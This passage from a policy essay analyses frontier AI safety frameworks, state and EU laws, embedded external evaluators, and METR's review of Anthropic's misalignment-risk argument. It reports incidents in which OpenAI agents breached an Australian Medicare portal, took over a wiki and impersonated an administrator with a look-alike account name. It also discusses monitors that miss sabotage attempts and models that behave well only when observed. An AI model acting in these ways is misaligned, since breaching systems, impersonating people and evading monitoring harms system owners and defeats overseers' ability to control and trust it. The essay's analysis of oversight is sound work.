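If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California could not penalise the company for breaking either of the other two promises. The Attorney General could argue that the other two documents also count, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. That definition fits the Preparedness Framework well and arguably fits the blog post, but the law's wording doesn't settle whether either one counts. OpenAI may have had good reasons for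 publishing its new rules quickly in a post, and nothing shows that it did so to avoid liability.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements, even outside their published frameworks, about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following those frameworks. A company with a vague framework therefore can't safely tell customers that it always tests within 14 days when it doesn't. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can avoid breaking it by saying less.

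### Rules that demand more detail

New York has the best chance among the states of correcting the incentive to write vague plans. If a framework has to describe the company's methods "in detail", a company that writes only "we will apply appropriate safeguards" may already have broken the law, even if it has kept that promise. The state could penalise it for failing to publish a compliant document, without having to prove anything about a model.

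Much depends on how the state interprets those two words. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. It could, for example, require every company to name the test it uses for each threshold and the result that would count as crossing it. Companies would still choose the tests and decide which results count, but they couldn't avoid liability simply by leaving these out.

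Illinois's audits will help less with this problem. An auditor can check whether a company tested its model and what the model scored, but if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to judge what is appropriate or accept the company's view. Other governments are also considering audits. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

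The European Code sets the most demanding standard for content. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This would bring a framework closer to a plan, because the company would have an estimate of how long it has to prepare.

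The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The American laws require a company to stop only if its own framework requires it to.

But the company still decides what is acceptable, and the Code requires only a "high-level description" of many of its procedures. It is also debatable whether a threshold such as "meaningful help to novices" can be measured. The Code also has a kind of competitor clause, which exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one.

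The Code relies more on officials than on the public to enforce this. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on sale. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Officials may therefore know things the public doesn't. For example, Mistral has signed the Code. If its models are advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, it may have a framework that the AI Office has seen and outside reviewers have not.

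The fines are for breaches of the AI Act itself, and a signatory doesn't automatically break European law by departing from the Code. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance either, so the Commission has some room to reject a framework that follows the Code's wording but does little to reduce risk.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

California chose this design deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, explains why this approach makes sense and how the state should put it into practice.

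Legislators face what has been called an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock bad rules into law, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, so that later laws can draw on evidence. The companies design their own procedures for managing risks because they have much of the technical knowledge, and the state checks what they say.

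The history of the frameworks supports part of this argument. In 2023 Anthropic promised a sixfold margin of computing power, a number it couldn't measure reliably, and it replaced the rule after about 13 months. If a law had copied the rule, a legislature might have taken much longer to replace it, and every developer might have spent years complying with it.

The law produces useful evidence only if companies disclose something specific. If five companies each published a different refusal rate that a model must reach before release, and one of them later had an accident, legislators could learn something from comparing the five. They would learn very little if all five had promised "appropriate" safeguards. Companies' incentive to write vaguely therefore weakens the best argument for leaving the wording to them.

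Singer and colleagues list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the early choices that will shape California's management of these risks for years. The evidence dilemma is a strong reason for the state not to choose the tests or the pass marks, since it could easily choose badly, but a weak reason for letting companies leave them out of their frameworks. A company that had to state its own pass mark could still change it when the science improved, and its explanation for the change would add to the evidence.

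Demanding this might lead companies to set very low pass marks, or to spend their time on whatever is easiest to count. Regulators could reduce the first problem by comparing companies with one another, and by seeking only small penalties from those that set a difficult target and narrowly miss it. SB 53 already allows these smaller penalties, because it bases the size of a penalty on how serious the violation was.

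*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, rejects the design more fundamentally. It argues that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its commitments and that no outside standard prevented this, and it calls for enforceable federal rules. Developers' history of rewriting their promises supports much of the complaint. SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change and justify it.

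Singer and colleagues don't regard SB 53 as sufficient either. They call it a "critical first step" and say California will need better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one writer to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They don't make its argument wrong, but they are relevant to its recommendation to trust companies to design their own procedures.

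### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce these requirements. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, and the Commission gained its powers to demand information, access models and order recalls only on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California has had most of a year to enforce its law, but the Carnegie report's summary of that period mentions no penalty.

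A penalty in California would normally become public, because the Attorney General has to sue for it. Earlier stages can stay hidden, because the state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports, employees' reports to the Attorney General, or companies' assessments of the models they use internally. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but without identifying the companies, so the public may not be able to tell whether several reports came from the same one.

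### Voluntary arrangements

Governments also still seek promises that carry no penalties. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards a self-regulatory standard for the industry. Londoño considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

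Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

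"Where appropriate" raises the same problem as the loose promise about testing for biological weapons, because a signatory that never allowed outside testing could say that such testing was never appropriate. The promise to send alerts has no deadline, so a company could send one six months after an incident and still claim to have kept its word. New York, by contrast, will require a report on the most serious incidents within 72 hours.

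Companies could give these promises legal force by copying them into their frameworks. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would share an alert about every serious incident within three days, California could penalise it for failing to do so. If the developer signed the Paris Call but left the promise out of its framework, it could break the promise without penalty under SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead the public about what it was doing.

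## What outsiders can check when a plan is vague or missing

Laws that require companies to keep their own commitments work only if someone can check whether they did. An overseer needs a claim that evidence could prove false, relevant evidence, access to that evidence, and the freedom to report the result.

Suppose a company states that its monitors catch at least 95% of its models' attempts to sabotage its work. Staff test this by staging 200 attempts, and the monitors catch 170, or 85%. A reviewer with access to the records can count the 30 misses and, if free to publish, tell the public that the company fell short of its stated rate.

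If the company had promised only "robust" monitoring, the reviewer could still count the 30 misses but couldn't say whether the company had broken its promise. If nobody had staged the attempts, the reviewer would have nothing to count. Access matters because a company that picks the examples can pick successes. If monitoring catches 85% of attempts, a random sample of 20 would include at least one miss about 96% of the time, but a sample chosen by the company might include none. If the company could veto the report, the public might hear only about the reviews that went well.

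### No plan, a vague plan, and secret evidence

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework as of June 2026. Outsiders can still test the models such companies release, and can do so more freely if the weights are available to download than through a company's website. But they can't find out in advance when the company would withhold a model, and they have no stated policy to hold the company to afterwards.

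Better access to evidence doesn't by itself let outsiders check a vague plan. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, so talk of auditing them is premature. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risk and gather evidence on them. This is sensible, because an investigator can measure how much sabotage a company's monitors miss even if the company has promised nothing about it. But the investigator then has to decide what result would be acceptable, and the company can dispute that standard instead of the finding.

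A plan can also be fairly precise while the evidence stays secret. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of progress, and METR spent weeks inside the company measuring the acceleration. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside scientists should only have to trust that evaluators aren't lying.

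Sometimes the company doesn't know the facts either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had a gap it had missed for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who compared Anthropic's earlier statements with what its staff believed at the time would have found no discrepancy. The reviewer would have had to test the classifiers or look through their records to find the gap.

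### METR's review of the claim that misalignment risk was low

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review of that argument, which they called "relatively lightweight". They had read the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic withheld from the public, but had not seen the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

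METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities prevent a model from carrying out a catastrophe whatever its aims, but this reason weakens as models become more capable. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

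METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. This is compatible with agreeing that the risk was low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods give the answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. After seeing the answer "low", the reader should still think there is about a 22% chance that the risk is high. The answer is probably correct, but it is weak evidence because the methods would often give it even if the risk were high.

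The wording of Anthropic's report makes its argument hard to disprove. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent; if each halves the odds of misalignment, four reduce the odds sixteenfold. But if all four would fail for the same kind of model, such as one that behaves well whenever it might be under observation, the other three add little to the first. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is weak evidence because the question is whether Claude is trustworthy.

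After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR did not reveal the examples, but it told readers that they had made its assessment more pessimistic, which is useful when the evidence has to stay secret. Someone with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and Anthropic will depend on monitoring more once its models are capable enough to do serious harm.

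Access can also expose plain mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company's summary of a small staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion about automated research if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

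### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in.

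Companies have therefore begun to let assessors work inside them. METR ran an early version of this in February and March 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents running inside a company without its permission. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still describe in general terms every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

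Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models).

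| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
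| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring planned | Saved copies of the model, records of training and tests, and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
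| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers working at OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay can give staff time to fix a weakness described in a finding. But if the model is already on sale, a finding published several months later may come too late to affect anyone's decision to use it.

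According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. This restriction matters more than an ordinary redaction. If that model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, the board's Safety and Security Committee would learn this because it receives the unredacted findings, but the public would not learn it from Transluce.

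The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a casual remark. But employees often know about a problem before there is any document to prove it, and OpenAI can decline to confirm what they report. Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

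The right to describe such limits is the best feature of these agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency", and Transluce will likewise report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo has already drawn attention to the limits on its access, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that they might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

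OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the November agreements do not meet that pledge. Transluce likewise describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

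### Who pays the assessors, and who can send them home

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a place to work. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

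Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That could pay for far more evaluators than nonprofits can now supply. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing that AI is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

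*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Professional rules would disqualify an accountant with comparable ties to a client. Gyges also considers METR too small to be an effective check, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

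METR's later reviews are good evidence against the suspicion that friendship would make it lenient. In October it called an Anthropic report far from adequate, and in November it concluded that the same report had understated how much AI was accelerating research. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic could end its evaluators' access, including METR's, after a review it disliked. The bad publicity would deter it only as long as people cared.

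### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

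Both judgments are reasonable. The harm was small, but for about three months the people responsible for the portal couldn't look for other damage, close the hole the agent had used or warn anyone affected. A delay like this can happen because a company doesn't notice a breach, a monitoring failure, or because it notices and tells nobody, a disclosure failure. To tell which occurred, an overseer needs to know both when the incident happened and when the company discovered it.

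Another disclosure also came late. Techdirt describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. In May, some of them posed as one of its administrators, using an account name that differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter. The incident became public only in September, and OpenAI seems to have known about it for months by then.

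By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Outsiders now know more about accidents at OpenAI than at companies that publish none, though the longer list doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are worse. But OpenAI chose when to publish, and the American states' incident rules use narrow definitions that might not have required a report on either the portal or the wiki. It would be useful for a company to promise that if a model enters a system without permission, it will tell the system's owner within, say, 72 hours of discovering this. Owners could check this promise themselves, because they would know when the company told them and could demand to know when it found out.

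### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are often the first to know that a company is not following its plan. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

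The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Deciding who is right would require seeing what the researchers sent to METR, what the policy allowed at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who worked on other things. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can mishandle them for good reasons. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who make trouble.

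Whoever is right, a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information will be more careful about what to tell an assessor. The assessors arrived at OpenAI only weeks after those job losses. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a list of what staff may tell embedded assessors without asking permission. Employees could then speak up without guessing what is allowed, and a court could tell whether someone had gone beyond the list.

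### What to keep secret, and from whom

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to keep some details secret. An attacker could use a complete test for bioweapons knowledge, a description of an unfixed weakness in the filters, or a detailed account of how a company guards its weights. But this risk does not justify hiding the test score, the required score, or the kinds of attacker the security is meant to stop.

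The argument about helping rivals, which Anthropic used to justify its November redactions, is harder to judge. If a race between AI companies is dangerous, publishing methods for faster research makes it more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Companies can also disclose such secrets when they want to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they published figures on how well their models predict text.

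Cotra makes the best case for publication. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details of their safety methods privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. Outside scientists would also be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed than the companies' staff, so they might settle on stricter standards. And if evaluators publish their evidence, other people can judge whether the evaluators are competent or too friendly. This would partly answer Gyges, because readers who could check METR's reasoning would not need to know whom its staff are friends with. Cotra accepts that there are limits. For instance, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

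Much of the conflict disappears if a regulator can see what the public can't. A regulator doesn't train models, so it can't use a company's methods the way a rival could, and unlike an invited assessor, it can't lose its access for writing a critical report. The European AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks. The table shows one way companies could divide the information.

| Information | For the public | For a regulator |
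|---|---|---|
| Required result for a safeguard, and the result achieved | In full | In full |
| Test of bioweapons knowledge | Subject, method and score | The questions and answers |
| Unfixed weakness in the filters | After the company has fixed it | Immediately |
| Examples of monitoring failures | How many, and of what kind | In full |
| How much AI is speeding up research | A range | Data on computing power, staffing and test scores |
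| Protection of model weights | The attackers it should stop | Inspection at the company, with no copies taken away |
| Break-ins by a company's models | Dates of the incident, its discovery and the warning to the owner | Technical details, after the owner has received them |
| Access that assessors requested and did not get | In full | In full, with the company's reasons |

A regulator can leak secrets or suffer a break-in, so it shouldn't hold copies of the plans for guarding weights. It also needs staff who understand the evidence, because an official who receives thousands of pages of training data and can't interpret them adds little to what the public already knows. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's work at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

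Companies could also keep some information secret for only a limited time. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 may be valuable to a competitor that winter but worth little two years later, when developers have moved on to other methods. Anthropic could promise to release the evidence it redacted from METR's November assessment at the end of 2028, except for anything that would still help an attacker. Other researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly, and both METR and Anthropic would know in advance that others would examine it.
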